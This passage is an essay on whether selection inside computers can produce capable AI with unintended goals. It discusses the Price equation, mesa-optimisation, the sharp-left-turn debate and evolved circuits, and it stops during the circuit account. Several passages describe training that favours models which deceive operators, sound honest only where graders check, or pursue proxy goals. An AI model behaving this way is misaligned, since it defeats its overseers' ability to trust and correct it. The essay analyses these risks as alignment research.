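# Internal selection and AI risk: whether designs chosen inside a computer can become dangerous without trial and error in the world

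## Where selection pressure comes from when designs are tested inside a computer

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common in a population when the organisms that carry them leave more offspring. It has produced wings, eyes and human intelligence. It has also produced animals that protect themselves, because those indifferent to their own survival tend to leave no descendants. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers use a related procedure. They generate many variants of a program, or many small changes to one program, score them, and keep those that score well. This is internal selection when it happens during development, before any variant acts in the outside world. External selection happens once finished systems are in use, when customers keep some and drop others, or some copies survive and others vanish.

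The distinction matters for arguments about AI risk. One common reassurance is that organisms became capable and self-interested over billions of years of living and dying in the world, while a program developed entirely on a company's servers has gone through nothing of the kind. If so, it is hard to see what selection pressure could have made the program capable and self-interested.

As it turns out, selection pressure takes much less than predators and famine.

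### The conditions for evolution by selection

The formulation that biologists and philosophers cite most often comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Fitness here means only how much a variant gets copied or continued relative to the others, not its strength or health.

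Lewontin pointed out that the list names no mechanism of inheritance, so genes are optional, and that it doesn't require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still takes a growing share of the population. Lewontin also gave an example without organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with an enzyme that copies them, and occasional copying errors produced mutants. When the mixture contained a chemical that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both took 1.0 minute. The experimenters created this selection pressure by choosing to add the chemical, and in an hour of unchecked growth it would increase the mutant's numbers relative to the ordinary type by a factor of about 40,000.

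Later work has refined the conditions for selection in ways that matter for computers. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) notes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that fitness need not be heritable, so long as the trait is. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation is taller, even if height then stops affecting how many offspring individuals have. Variation need not be random and can even be biased towards improvement, though selection then explains less of the result. Biological theory also makes no important distinction between natural and artificial selection, although the outcome may depend greatly on whether people choose what gets copied, as breeders do, or the surroundings determine it, as in an ecosystem.

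Godfrey-Smith argues that culling is part of evolution by selection but not sufficient for it. If a disease kills more of type B than of type A and nobody reproduces, the share of A rises through culling alone. Similarly, a company that tests fifty models and deletes forty-nine is culling them. The process becomes evolutionary only if the company uses the survivor as the starting point for the next fifty.

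AI development meets the conditions for selection fairly easily. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a page from a textbook on AI safety, goes through them: AI systems differ from one another, later systems retain traits of earlier ones through copying or learning, and people more often copy the systems that seem more useful. Those systems need not actually be more useful. The conditions require only that something, called the selector, makes copying depend on traits, and the selector need not be a good measure of anything.

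### Stand-ins for life and death

The idea that judgment could take the place of natural selection is about as old as computer science. Turing (1950) proposed programming a child's mind and educating it, rather than programming an adult mind, and trying one child machine after another to see which learned better. He compared this process to evolution, in which the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" corresponds to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness does not have to wait for a lucky mutation to fix it.

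The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed an answer to where the experimenter's judgment comes from, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* traces through his papers of 1960 and 1974. He held that all gains in knowledge go back to blind variation and selective retention, which means trying things without foresight and keeping what works. Evolution also produced shortcuts this way, and these do some of the selecting themselves. An animal that can see a cliff, for example, can reject that path without falling off it. Campbell called this vicarious selection because the shortcut stands in for direct trial, and he counted the bat's echolocation and the blind person's cane among the examples. His 1974 version has ten levels, from bacteria that search for food with no memory, through habit, instinct, imitation and language, to science.

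Learning from reward fits this scheme. The preface to Campbell's last paper, published in the journal Evolution and Cognition (1997), quotes a summary by Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution. They say natural selection has arranged the sensations of reward and punishment so that learning normally favours behaviour useful for survival and reproduction. The pain of a burnt hand, for example, stands in for death by fire. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, adds that these stand-ins form a nested hierarchy, because a stored selector can itself vary. An AI developer does something similar when it replaces a scoring model it has trained after finding that the model rewards the wrong answers.

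Campbell warned that later selectors are more efficient than the ones they replace, but not necessarily more accurate. For example, a sweet taste stands in for food value, but saccharin is sweet and has none. In AI, such a stand-in is called a proxy, a measurable score used in place of what the selector's designer wants.

*Popper and Darwinism* (2010) reports that the philosopher of science Karl Popper took the term "evolutionary epistemology" from Campbell. Popper drew the most quoted lesson, that people can let their hypotheses die in their place. A scientist with a wrong theory of bridges loses the theory but survives. The experiment that refutes the theory still takes place in the real world, whereas a simulator removes both the danger to the scientist and the contact with the world, at least during the test.

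Heintz objects to Campbell's assumption that science proceeds by blind variation and selective retention. The objection is reasonable, since scientists' guesses are plainly better than blind ones. It matters little for internal selection, because directed variation still satisfies Godfrey-Smith's conditions. But if an engineer or a language model proposes the variants, much of the winner's quality may come from the proposer, and the selector may have done little more than discard the failures.

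### Four kinds of selector

Selectors differ mainly in how much of the world takes part in the verdict.

| Selector | How it reaches a verdict | What it contains of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Physical test | Someone builds the design and tries it | Everything present at the test, including facts nobody knows |
| Simulator or stored data | A program computes a score from equations or past measurements | What people have measured or written down |
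| Exact checker | A program applies a formal rule, as when it verifies each step of a proof | The rule, and nothing else |
| Learned or human judge | A person rates the result, or a model trained on such ratings does | What the judge knows and is able to notice |

A physical test on a laboratory bench still counts as internal selection, because it takes place before the system is deployed. Bench tests are useful because the experimenter doesn't need to understand what is being tested. Humidity in the room can affect the result even if nobody considered it, whereas a simulator includes humidity only if somebody thought to add it. Designs that do well in simulation often do worse in reality, and engineers call this loss of performance the reality gap.

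Exact checkers and judges fail in nearly opposite ways. A proof checker can't be flattered, but it will accept a correct proof of a useless theorem. Similarly, a program can pass every test in a software suite and still do something awful in a case the tests omit. A judge can assess qualities that nobody knows how to formalise, such as whether an explanation is clear, but can be wrong about them for the same reason. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Harris (2026) draws a similar line between fitness that depends on objective performance at computational tasks and fitness that depends on human judgment, for instance after a conversation with the system. According to Harris, people keep control of both kinds of fitness as long as they control which programs get computing resources.

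Real development mixes these four sources. A coding model might learn from stored text, practise against software tests, have its style scored by another trained model, and then go to human reviewers who decide whether to release it.

### Gradient descent and reinforcement learning

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable values called parameters. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes their training as function approximation, which means adjusting the parameters in small steps to reduce the network's error in matching a desired relation between inputs and outputs.

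The usual method is gradient descent. For each parameter, the training program calculates how the error would change if that parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and its error is (x − 3)². At x = 1 the error is 4 and its slope is −4, so the error falls as x rises. With a step size of 0.1, x moves to 1.4 and the error drops to 2.56. The program then repeats the calculation from 1.4. For a large network, it adjusts billions of parameters at once.

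Reinforcement learning is used when nobody can supply the desired output but something can score an attempt. The model tries actions, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Turing described the principle in 1950, writing that events shortly before a reward become more likely to recur and events shortly before a punishment become less likely to. Modern systems usually use gradient descent to strengthen what scored well.

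On a strict reading of Lewontin, plain gradient descent is not selection, because there is only one model and no version of it leaves more copies than another. Gabora (2013) made a related point about art, using Picasso's *Guernica* as the test case. She argued that sketches made in sequence are not a generation from which the artist selects, because each sketch changes the criteria for judging the next. The successive states of a network aren't a generation either, since each overwrites the last. The parallel is only partial, because the rule for scoring a network usually stays the same while the network changes.

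The best case on the other side is mathematical. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts with a population of variants that differ in their parameter values. Selection moves the population's average by an amount that depends on two things: how steeply fitness rises with the parameter, and how much the variants differ. Now squeeze the population until its members are almost identical. In the limit the slope becomes the gradient, and what remains is a rule for updating a single set of parameters:

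change = metric × force + bias + noise

Natural selection and gradient descent both fit a form with a force, a metric and a bias. The force is the slope of performance. The metric rescales the step. The spread of traits does this in a biological population, and the curvature of the error surface does it in some optimisation methods. Bias includes other influences such as momentum, the tendency of an update to continue in the direction of earlier ones.

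Frank acknowledges that the law is a way of dividing any change into parts, not an empirical hypothesis. The same algebra also covers Bayesian updating, the revision of probabilities in the light of evidence. In both neural network training and the evolution of finches, the direction of change depends on the score, and a trait that the score favours will tend to grow. But the law does not show that traits spread through neural networks the way they spread through finches.

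Reinforcement learning is closer to biological selection. Suppose a model makes a hundred different attempts at a task. A grader scores them, and the update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent in the next hundred. This process has variation, fitness and heredity, with attempts in place of organisms. Lewontin's definition of selection applies without modification when a company trains several versions of a model, keeps the best and builds the next generation from it.

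### What a selector can pass on

A selector inside a computer can therefore supply selection pressure. Whether that pressure can fit a design to the physical world depends on the information available to the selector.

Turing noted that if a teacher communicates only by reward and punishment, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by a game of Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", takes many blows before learning it. Simple selection has a similar limit. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates conveys at most about ten bits, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no answers. Gradient descent is much faster partly because each step provides a separate correction for every parameter.

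The more serious limit is that selection cannot favour designs for fitting a fact that the selector has no information about. Two worlds might differ only in how a certain alloy cracks in the cold. If the selector has no measurement of that alloy, and no law from which its behaviour follows, every candidate design gets the same score in both worlds, and the same design wins. The winner may happen to suit one of the worlds, but not because of selection.

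Information theory has a general version of this, the data-processing inequality. Write I(A; B) for how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If a design depends on the world only by way of the selector, then

I(design; world) ≤ I(selector; world)

and no amount of computing raises the left side above the right. Facts about the world have to enter somewhere, as recorded data, as known laws, or as measurements that somebody once took. Erden puts the point bluntly: no model, however large, can learn from data that its training set lacks.

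That is true, but it is easy to read too much into it, partly because the condition "only by way of the selector" rarely holds. The starting design also carries information, and so does whatever proposes the variants. For example, a language model trained on the metallurgy literature may suggest the right alloy even when the scoring program contains no metallurgy. The finished design should therefore be compared with the whole development process that produced it.

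The limit also applies only to facts, not to their consequences. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a program that plays against itself under those rules can find strong moves that no human player had found. The program has only worked out what the rules already implied, but for practical purposes the result can be as new as a newly learned fact about the world. Physics is somewhat similar where the governing equations are well known and a computer can solve them, but much less so where the equations are intractable or the relevant quantities haven't been measured. So the information argument doesn't show that internal selection must fail in the world. Whether it does depends on what people in each field already know and what they can compute from it.

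Earlier trial and error by other people explains much of the original puzzle, because the computer holds the results. A simulator's equations passed tests in earlier experiments, and a training text on carpentry records what carpenters learned by spoiling a lot of wood.

### Effectiveness and motive

The worry about dangerous AI combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is about effectiveness, meaning whether the system can act successfully in the physical world, including in situations unlike those it was selected in. The other is about motive, meaning which outcomes the system's behaviour steers towards when several are possible. Motive in this sense doesn't require feelings.

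In nature, selection depends on reproduction, so the same test that improves an animal's skills also favours concern for its own survival. Selection inside a computer can develop skills and motives separately. Engineers can select bridge designs for strength through a thousand rounds without producing a bridge that has any drive to preserve itself. A chatbot might acquire a strong tendency to say whatever pleases its grader while being unable to do much in the world beyond talking.

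The reassurance at the start contains two claims. The first is that the design was never tested in the world, which concerns its effectiveness, and the information argument shows how to check this. The second is that the design never had to survive, which concerns its motives, and here the information argument is of little help. A selector with accurate physics may still favour designs that deceive their operators, if deception raises the score. To say anything about motive, we need to know which traits go along with high scores and how fast those traits spread.

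### The Price equation

The standard tool for that is an equation published by George Price in the early 1970s. Let z be the amount of some trait in each design, and let w be each design's relative fitness, meaning its number of copies divided by the average number. Then the change in the average value of z over one round is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive if designs with more of the trait get copied more, negative if they get copied less, and zero if copying and the trait are unrelated. The transmission term, which Harris calls the mutation term, measures how the trait changes in copying. In it, Δz is the difference in the trait between a design and its own descendants, and E averages over all designs, weighted by fitness.

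The derivation doesn't depend on biology. Each design counts in proportion to its copies and passes on z + Δz, so the new average of the trait is the average of w(z + Δz) over the old designs. Subtracting the old average, z̄, leaves the average of wz minus z̄, plus the average of wΔz. Since w averages exactly 1, the average of wz minus z̄ is by definition the covariance of w and z.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 designs carry a trait, so z is 1 for those 20 and 0 for the rest. Carriers have fitness 1.5, the others have fitness 1.0, and copies are faithful, so the transmission term is zero. The next round has 30 copies of carriers for every 80 copies of the others, so the trait's share is 30/110, or about 27%. The equation gives the same answer. Average fitness is 1.1, so a carrier's relative fitness is 1.5/1.1, or 1.364. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.364 − 0.2 = 0.073, so the trait's share rises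 7.3 points, from 20% to 27.3%.

The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 0.25 and multiplies by 1.5 every round, so the share of carriers reaches 36% after two rounds, 65% after five and 94% after ten. An advantage that looks modest in any one comparison therefore spreads the trait to nearly every design in ten rounds, which might take an afternoon in a laboratory.

The transmission term can change these results considerably. If one in ten copies of a carrier loses the trait, the share rises to only 24.5% in the first round and eventually levels off at 70%. If instead the trait has no effect on fitness, but the program that writes the new designs inserts it into one in ten of those that lacked it, the share rises from 20% to 28% in a single round, slightly more than it did through selection alone. In biology, the average effect of mutation on fitness is usually harmful. As Harris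 points out, AI systems that design their successors make large, directed changes, so for them this term may be large.

If z is fitness itself and copying is faithful, average fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by its mean. This is Fisher's fundamental theorem. In the example, the rise is 0.04/1.1, which takes the average from 1.10 to about 1.14. Average fitness, which here means average success with this particular selector, therefore rises only while designs differ in fitness.

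The selection term also does not depend on why a trait is correlated with copying. The 20 carriers may solve problems better. They may all descend from one good ancestor and share a trait that does nothing. Or the trait may be a confident tone that leads the judge to score wrong answers as correct. In every case, if the fitnesses stay at 1.5 and 1.0, the trait's share after ten rounds is 94%.

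## Human evolution as the only example of general intelligence made by selection

Humans are the only known case of selection producing general intelligence, the ability to learn almost any kind of task. People who worry about AI risk usually draw two lessons from human evolution. The first is that selection can produce abilities that extend far beyond the tasks it selected for, since brains that evolved for life as hunter-gatherers later designed rockets. The second is that the minds it produces may not share the goal they were selected for, since selection favoured people who left descendants, yet many people now use contraception.

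### From hunting and gathering to the Moon

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, used the rocket example to explain why he expected some AI eventually to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without explicit training for its most skilled feats. Humans reached the Moon without first spending many generations "killing off the least-successful rocket engineers". Soares called the expected jump in ability the sharp left turn, and expected the methods that had kept earlier systems well behaved to stop working when it happened. Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes the passage in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and reviews the long argument it started.

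The genome has little room for knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put its capacity at about 750 megabytes (3 billion DNA bases at two bits each) in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), contrasts the genome with the more than 100 trillion synapses, or connections between nerve cells, in the neocortex. Byrnes later conceded that a count of synapses doesn't measure stored information, but the gap is so wide that he still thinks people learn almost everything they know after birth. So selection produced the ability to learn, and people used that ability to acquire knowledge such as rocketry.

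Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that culture explains the sudden rise in human abilities. Humans pass on some of what they learn, so each generation starts with better material to learn from, whereas in other species what an animal learns is lost when it dies. To estimate the effect, Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns reaches the next, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The inputs are guesses, and the comparison depends on treating one brain update as worth at least as much as one generation of selection. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times as fast.

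Selection never tested human brains on rocketry, but people still needed trial and error to build rockets. Rocket engineers blew up many of them, and they inherited chemistry and metallurgy from people who had spent centuries on experiments. The rocket example therefore supports the claim that selection in one setting can produce a learner that succeeds in another, given records to study and a chance to experiment. It doesn't support the broader claim that a mind can design a working rocket without anybody trying one. A model trained on human text has many of these records from the start.

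Byrnes thinks accounts like Pope's overstate the role of experiment. People also judge ideas by whether they make sense and fit what is already known. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics. In the experimental sciences, some researchers make far more lasting progress per measurement than others, and sometimes the necessary data are already in published papers but have been poorly analysed. Natural selection does not involve such judgment, which is why it works only where an extraordinary amount of trial and error is possible.

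That seems right, but the mathematical example is the furthest from rocketry. Mathematicians work out consequences, which doesn't require knowing how an alloy cracks in the cold. Good judgment reduces the number of experiments a rocket needs, perhaps by a lot, but the history of rocketry gives no reason to think it reduces the number to zero.

### The criterion and the goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the standard version of the lesson about motive in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what a system was optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for an object that would, but the cap itself has no goal. An optimiser, in their sense, searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented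 inside it.

Training is an optimiser of this kind, since it searches through possible networks. If it produces a network that also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimiser. The base objective is the criterion training uses to select networks, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses to select plans. Programmers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective the training search found that gave good performance in training.

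Their toy example is a model that learns to find its way through mazes. It gets 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. A model that heads for doors and a model that heads for red things get the same score in every training maze, so the score can't favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the model that heads for red things will navigate competently to the wrong place. Selection using only red doors can't favour the right goal, just as a selector that lacks the facts about an alloy can't favour the right alloy.

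Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as another example. To a first approximation, the criterion in natural selection is inclusive genetic fitness, meaning the success of an individual's genes in later generations, including the copies that relatives carry. Plants meet it through fixed responses. Humans make plans, but rarely to spread their own gene variants, so in new circumstances they can do badly by the criterion that shaped them. Choosing not to have children may be an example. Hubinger and colleagues write in a footnote that they do not expect the comparison to hold up under intense scrutiny, and they offer it as an evocative analogy "and, to some extent, an existence proof".

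Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it much more. In the 2022 passage that Byrnes quotes, Soares points out that apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, since they can't reason about genetic fitness. When their descendants became able to, they didn't start eating and mating for the sake of fitness, and they even invented condoms.

Yudkowsky, writing the same year, explained why abilities should carry over to new circumstances better than goals do. Wrong beliefs lead a creature to make wrong predictions, which put it at a disadvantage in any environment, so there is steady pressure towards accurate beliefs. But a wrong goal is a disadvantage only when it leads to different actions from those favoured by the selection criterion, which may hardly ever have happened in the environment where selection took place.

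Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, separates two claims that people tend to conflate. The more modest one is that humans trade genetic fitness off against other things they value. Soares asks whether you would accept being killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who valued only genetic fitness would eagerly accept. The modest claim is hard to dispute. A reader of the essay points out that evolutionary psychologists reached the same view in the late 1980s, when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby described people as carrying out particular adaptations, such as those concerned with food, mates and kin, that tended to correlate with fitness in ancestral conditions.

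The stronger claim is that if an AI cared about human good only in the way that humans care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. By 2025, according to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, the evolutionary example had become the primary argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that gradient descent will fail at alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. The argument appears in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For". It depends on training resembling natural selection closely enough that an AI is likely to diverge from its training objective as humans diverged from fitness. Most objections dispute that resemblance.

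### What in AI development corresponds to evolution

Byrnes argued in 2021 that the analogy with evolution requires three things. First, people write a search process that finds another algorithm. Second, the search does the real design work, so its programmers have no idea how the result works. Third, the result is intelligent by itself once the search has stopped, just as a person can answer a hard question without further evolution. Byrnes expected AGI to involve at most two of the three. He preferred to compare the genome with the code that engineers write, a human lifetime of learning with training, and an adult with the trained model. In this comparison, engineers do the design work that evolution did.

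Byrnes's reasons were partly historical. People who wanted a wing-flapping machine studied birds and aerodynamics, and didn't run an automated search over body plans. Researchers also invented every well-known learning algorithm by hand. He thinks the underlying reason is that automated search is good at finding programs that are very complicated but take little computation to run, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of computation and rest on a few simple ideas. If testing each candidate learner takes months, a project gets only dozens of bits of information from the search, far too few to design a learner from scratch. Even if the search succeeded, the resulting learner would probably run slowly, because it would have to do everything, including sorting lists, by multiplying matrices.

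He wrote that his argument is weakest if the search produces a model that knows a lot and can keep learning without further help. In that case, he said, the evolution analogy would plausibly hold. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already had part of this combination.

Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, goes much further and compares gradient descent with evolution and in-context learning with human learning. In-context learning is what a language model does when it picks up a task from instructions or examples in its input, while its parameters stay the same. Buckman points out that gradient descent needs far more text than any person reads, and that training on a new skill can wreck an old one, whereas a model in use can learn from a handful of examples, as people do. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a model at the start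 of a session already knows vastly more than a newborn. Still, language models come close enough to Byrnes's exception that his 2021 argument no longer rules out the analogy for them.

Even where the argument succeeds, it is little reason to expect an AGI to have safe motives. Byrnes expected very difficult problems in matching an AGI's goals to its designers' intentions, however people build it.

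Pope uses a similar mapping but draws a more reassuring conclusion. He describes natural selection as a search over learning processes. Each brain started nearly from scratch, learned over billions of steps and was lost at death, and selection then made one small adjustment to the genes. Culture preserved an enormous amount of learning that had previously been lost. AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large training run, so they have no comparable store of lost learning to recover. Pope compares what a developer would have to do to repeat the human leap for the same reasons to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. The developer would have to give a learner billions of times more optimisation than the process supervising it and then leave it alone.

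On motive, he denies that contraception is a case of a system trained in one environment misbehaving in another, because no person was trained on the savanna and then deployed in a city. Ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, with the same reward circuitry but different experiences, so we can learn little from their different behaviour about what a finished model will do with unfamiliar inputs.

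In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) objects on two points. Pope allows that AI might still progress very fast if AI systems improve AI research or collect their own training data, but these seem to Mowshowitz to be the same mechanisms that Pope credits for the human leap. Pope also says we should stop citing evolution once we understand what caused the human leap and see that AI development lacks that cause. Mowshowitz replies that hardly any historical comparison would meet that standard.

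Byrnes gives the better reply on motive, and he accepts Pope's mapping. He also agrees with Pope that training differs too much from evolution for detailed lessons. He imagines a designer called Ev 100,000 years ago who wants humans to spread their genes and, unlike natural selection, can think ahead. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food, tests the design in the Africa of the time, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, Ozempic and hormonal birth control. The drives she chose all still work, but people have since invented options she never considered, and some of these satisfy a drive without serving its purpose.

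Pope is right that modern humans are fresh training runs, but the problem then lies in their reward system, which evolved in one set of circumstances and trains them in another. Much the same problem would arise with an AI that keeps learning after release from a grader its developers wrote for the situations they had thought of.

### Whether humans failed by evolution's measure

Some critics deny that evolution failed to align humans with genetic fitness. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, measures success by the number of copies of human genes and puts humans more than 10,000 times above what would be expected of a typical great ape species. Cannell argues that if intelligence normally led creatures to abandon reproduction, we should find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders stopped reproducing. In Cannell's view, the evolved drives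 work well enough together, and they don't have to work in every individual. Cannell adds that some people do seem to care about something like genetic fitness, and that genes for caring about it would become more common if the other drives began to fail.

The best reply, from the discussion under Cannell's essay, is that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the total population shrinks. Suppose that half a population carries a gene, and that carriers have 1.1 surviving offspring each while everyone else has 1.0. If the gene also does general damage that cuts everyone's offspring by a fifth, to 0.88 and 0.80, the population shrinks by 16% in a generation. The gene's share still rises from 50% to 52.4%, as it would have without the damage. The Price equation divides by average fitness, so anything that changes everyone's fitness by the same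 proportion cancels out. The fact that there are eight billion people is therefore poor evidence that human desires match what selection favoured.

Cannell answers that the choice of measure doesn't matter, because humans aren't a failure by any reasonable measure, and the disaster people fear from AI is human extinction. This is a fair point about the scale of the mismatch so far. The argument from missing ruins is weaker, because we also don't know of any earlier species that reached this stage and survived, so there is no record of attempts from which to work out a failure rate. Cannell also acknowledges that we could only have this discussion in a world where our ancestors kept reproducing.

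In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares look at what people do when they have the choice. Sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas a person who cared about spreading their genes would pay the bank. In the most industrialised regions, births per woman fell from roughly three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023. They also imagine a treatment that prevents all disease by replacing a child's DNA with other molecular machinery. They expect that most parents would eventually be delighted with it, although it would end their genetic line. These examples are persuasive about what parents value but less so as a forecast of what selection will produce, because people who want large families will leave more descendants, and desires can change over generations as a result. It is unclear whether that will happen before technology changes the situation again.

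Part of the difficulty is that evolution had no intentions to judge the result against. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critique of the 2025 book, first objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals. Soares agrees, and thinks this makes matters worse, since a powerful AI might dismiss muddled human wishes on the same grounds. But AI developers do have intentions, and a model that ignored them would be a failure even if there were a billion copies of it. Cannell's measure of human success has no obvious counterpart in a software company.

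Kaj Sotala (2023), in an essay alternatively titled *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from evolution's lack of a goal. Fitness measures how strongly selection acts, and what selection favours varies with the surroundings. The developers of an image classifier always select for classifying pictures the way they want, so we should expect the classifier to stick to its task better than evolved creatures do. A constant criterion does help, but it wasn't enough in the red-door mazes, where the rule "reach a door" was also constant but nothing distinguished reaching a door from reaching something red.

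### Information, feedback and foresight

Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in how much can change in each step, what the feedback measures, and whether anyone plans ahead.

| | Natural selection on humans | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Information per step | A few bits per generation, stored in a genome of about 750 megabytes | A separate correction to each of billions of parameters for every batch of text |
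| Directness of feedback | Depends on surviving offspring, and leaves out what an individual saw or thought | Can depend on the content of an answer, or of the reasoning that led to it |
| Foresight | None | Developers can test for expected failures and change the training |

Training gets more information per step than natural selection did, so it can fit a model to its score far more closely than selection could fit a brain to fitness. A commenter on Pope's essay reads this as an implicit argument against the standard story of AI risk, but keeps wavering over whether the difference matters. Yudkowsky and Soares think it does, and that it makes the problem worse. They argue that a genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so selection used a shortcut and produced some people who really do care about honesty. Gradient descent can store a huge number of separate conversational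 patterns in a model, so such shortcuts are less necessary. On this view, a model could learn to sound honest wherever its grader rewards that, without coming to care about honesty in general.

The difference could help or hurt, because a close fit to the score is good only if the score rewards the right behavior. Precise feedback removes much of the lying that graders catch, but training can preserve the kinds of lies they miss.

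A clearer reason for hope is that AI training can give more direct feedback than natural selection could. In a critique of the book from the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith points out that selection couldn't have aimed human motives at genetic fitness, because no human had the concept until quite recently. A language model learns what "helpful" and "honest" mean from human text before its developers train it to behave that way. Carlsmith grants that understanding a concept doesn't make anyone care about it, but already having the concept removes one clear cause of the mismatch between human motives and genetic fitness.

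Foresight also helps developers, though Ev had some and was still surprised. Her larger disadvantage was that she left for 100,000 years. Developers can watch their systems at work, and Byrnes thinks supervision during use helps more than any amount of testing beforehand, because tests can't cover options that the system hasn't invented yet. He doubts that this supervision will last if AI systems come to develop and act on new ideas faster than people can follow. How closely human evolution resembles AI development therefore depends partly on how much developers let AI systems do unsupervised, a decision that nobody had to make in the human case.

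### Possible, but how likely?

The human example works well as an existence proof. It shows that selection can produce abilities for tasks it never tested, and that a product of selection need not pursue the criterion that shaped it. Despite his objections, Byrnes accepts evolution as an illustration in this sense.

Human evolution is a single case, so we can't use it to estimate how often selection produces general intelligence, or how often the resulting minds have goals other than what they were selected for. It also isn't a random case, since only creatures with general intelligence ask the question. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that if evolution ran again from around the jellyfish stage, it would almost certainly not produce the same values, and that replacing natural selection with gradient descent makes the result even harder to predict. They mean this as a warning against expecting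 AI to turn out kind, but it is also a reason not to put a number on the chance that a trained model will go wrong in the way humans supposedly did.

We need evidence from trained models for that, and Carlsmith complains that people often read it selectively. They count a model that behaves badly in an unfamiliar situation as a sign that alignment is hard, but ignore models that behave well in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith argues that anyone who counts the failures as evidence should also count the successes.

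## Circuits, antennas and racing drones: selection in the world and in a simulator

Engineers who design hardware by selection record the settings, the scores and often the failures. Their results therefore show how a design depends on what selected it more directly than human evolution does, since that happened only once and nobody recorded the scores. Three well-documented cases differ widely in how much selection relied on the physical world. A circuit evolved through physical tests of every candidate on a real chip. An antenna for a NASA mission evolved in a simulator, and engineers measured it only after it was finished. A racing drone's control program learned in a simulator that its developers had corrected with flight data.

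### A circuit evolved on a real chip

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes the first circuit evolved directly on a reconfigurable chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change at any time. Thompson used a corner of 10 × 10 cells. A single string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and where it got its inputs.

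The circuit had to tell apart two tones, one at 1,000 cycles a second and the other at 10,000, by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought it couldn't be done. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, so the cells had to time cycles that lasted about 100,000 times longer than their own delays.

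Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate designs and builds the next population by mixing and randomly altering the better ones. It started from 50 random bit strings. Each candidate configured the chip and received ten half-second bursts of tone, five of each of the two tones in random order, while another circuit measured its average output. Candidates scored higher the more their output differed between the tones. The best candidate went into the next generation unchanged, and the other 49 places went to offspring of the higher-ranked candidates, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. The run lasted 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 physical tests of five seconds each, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

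The best of the first 50 candidates produced 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best candidate was basically copying its input to its output. Later, the best candidates produced waveforms that Thompson said would look utterly absurd to a digital designer. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

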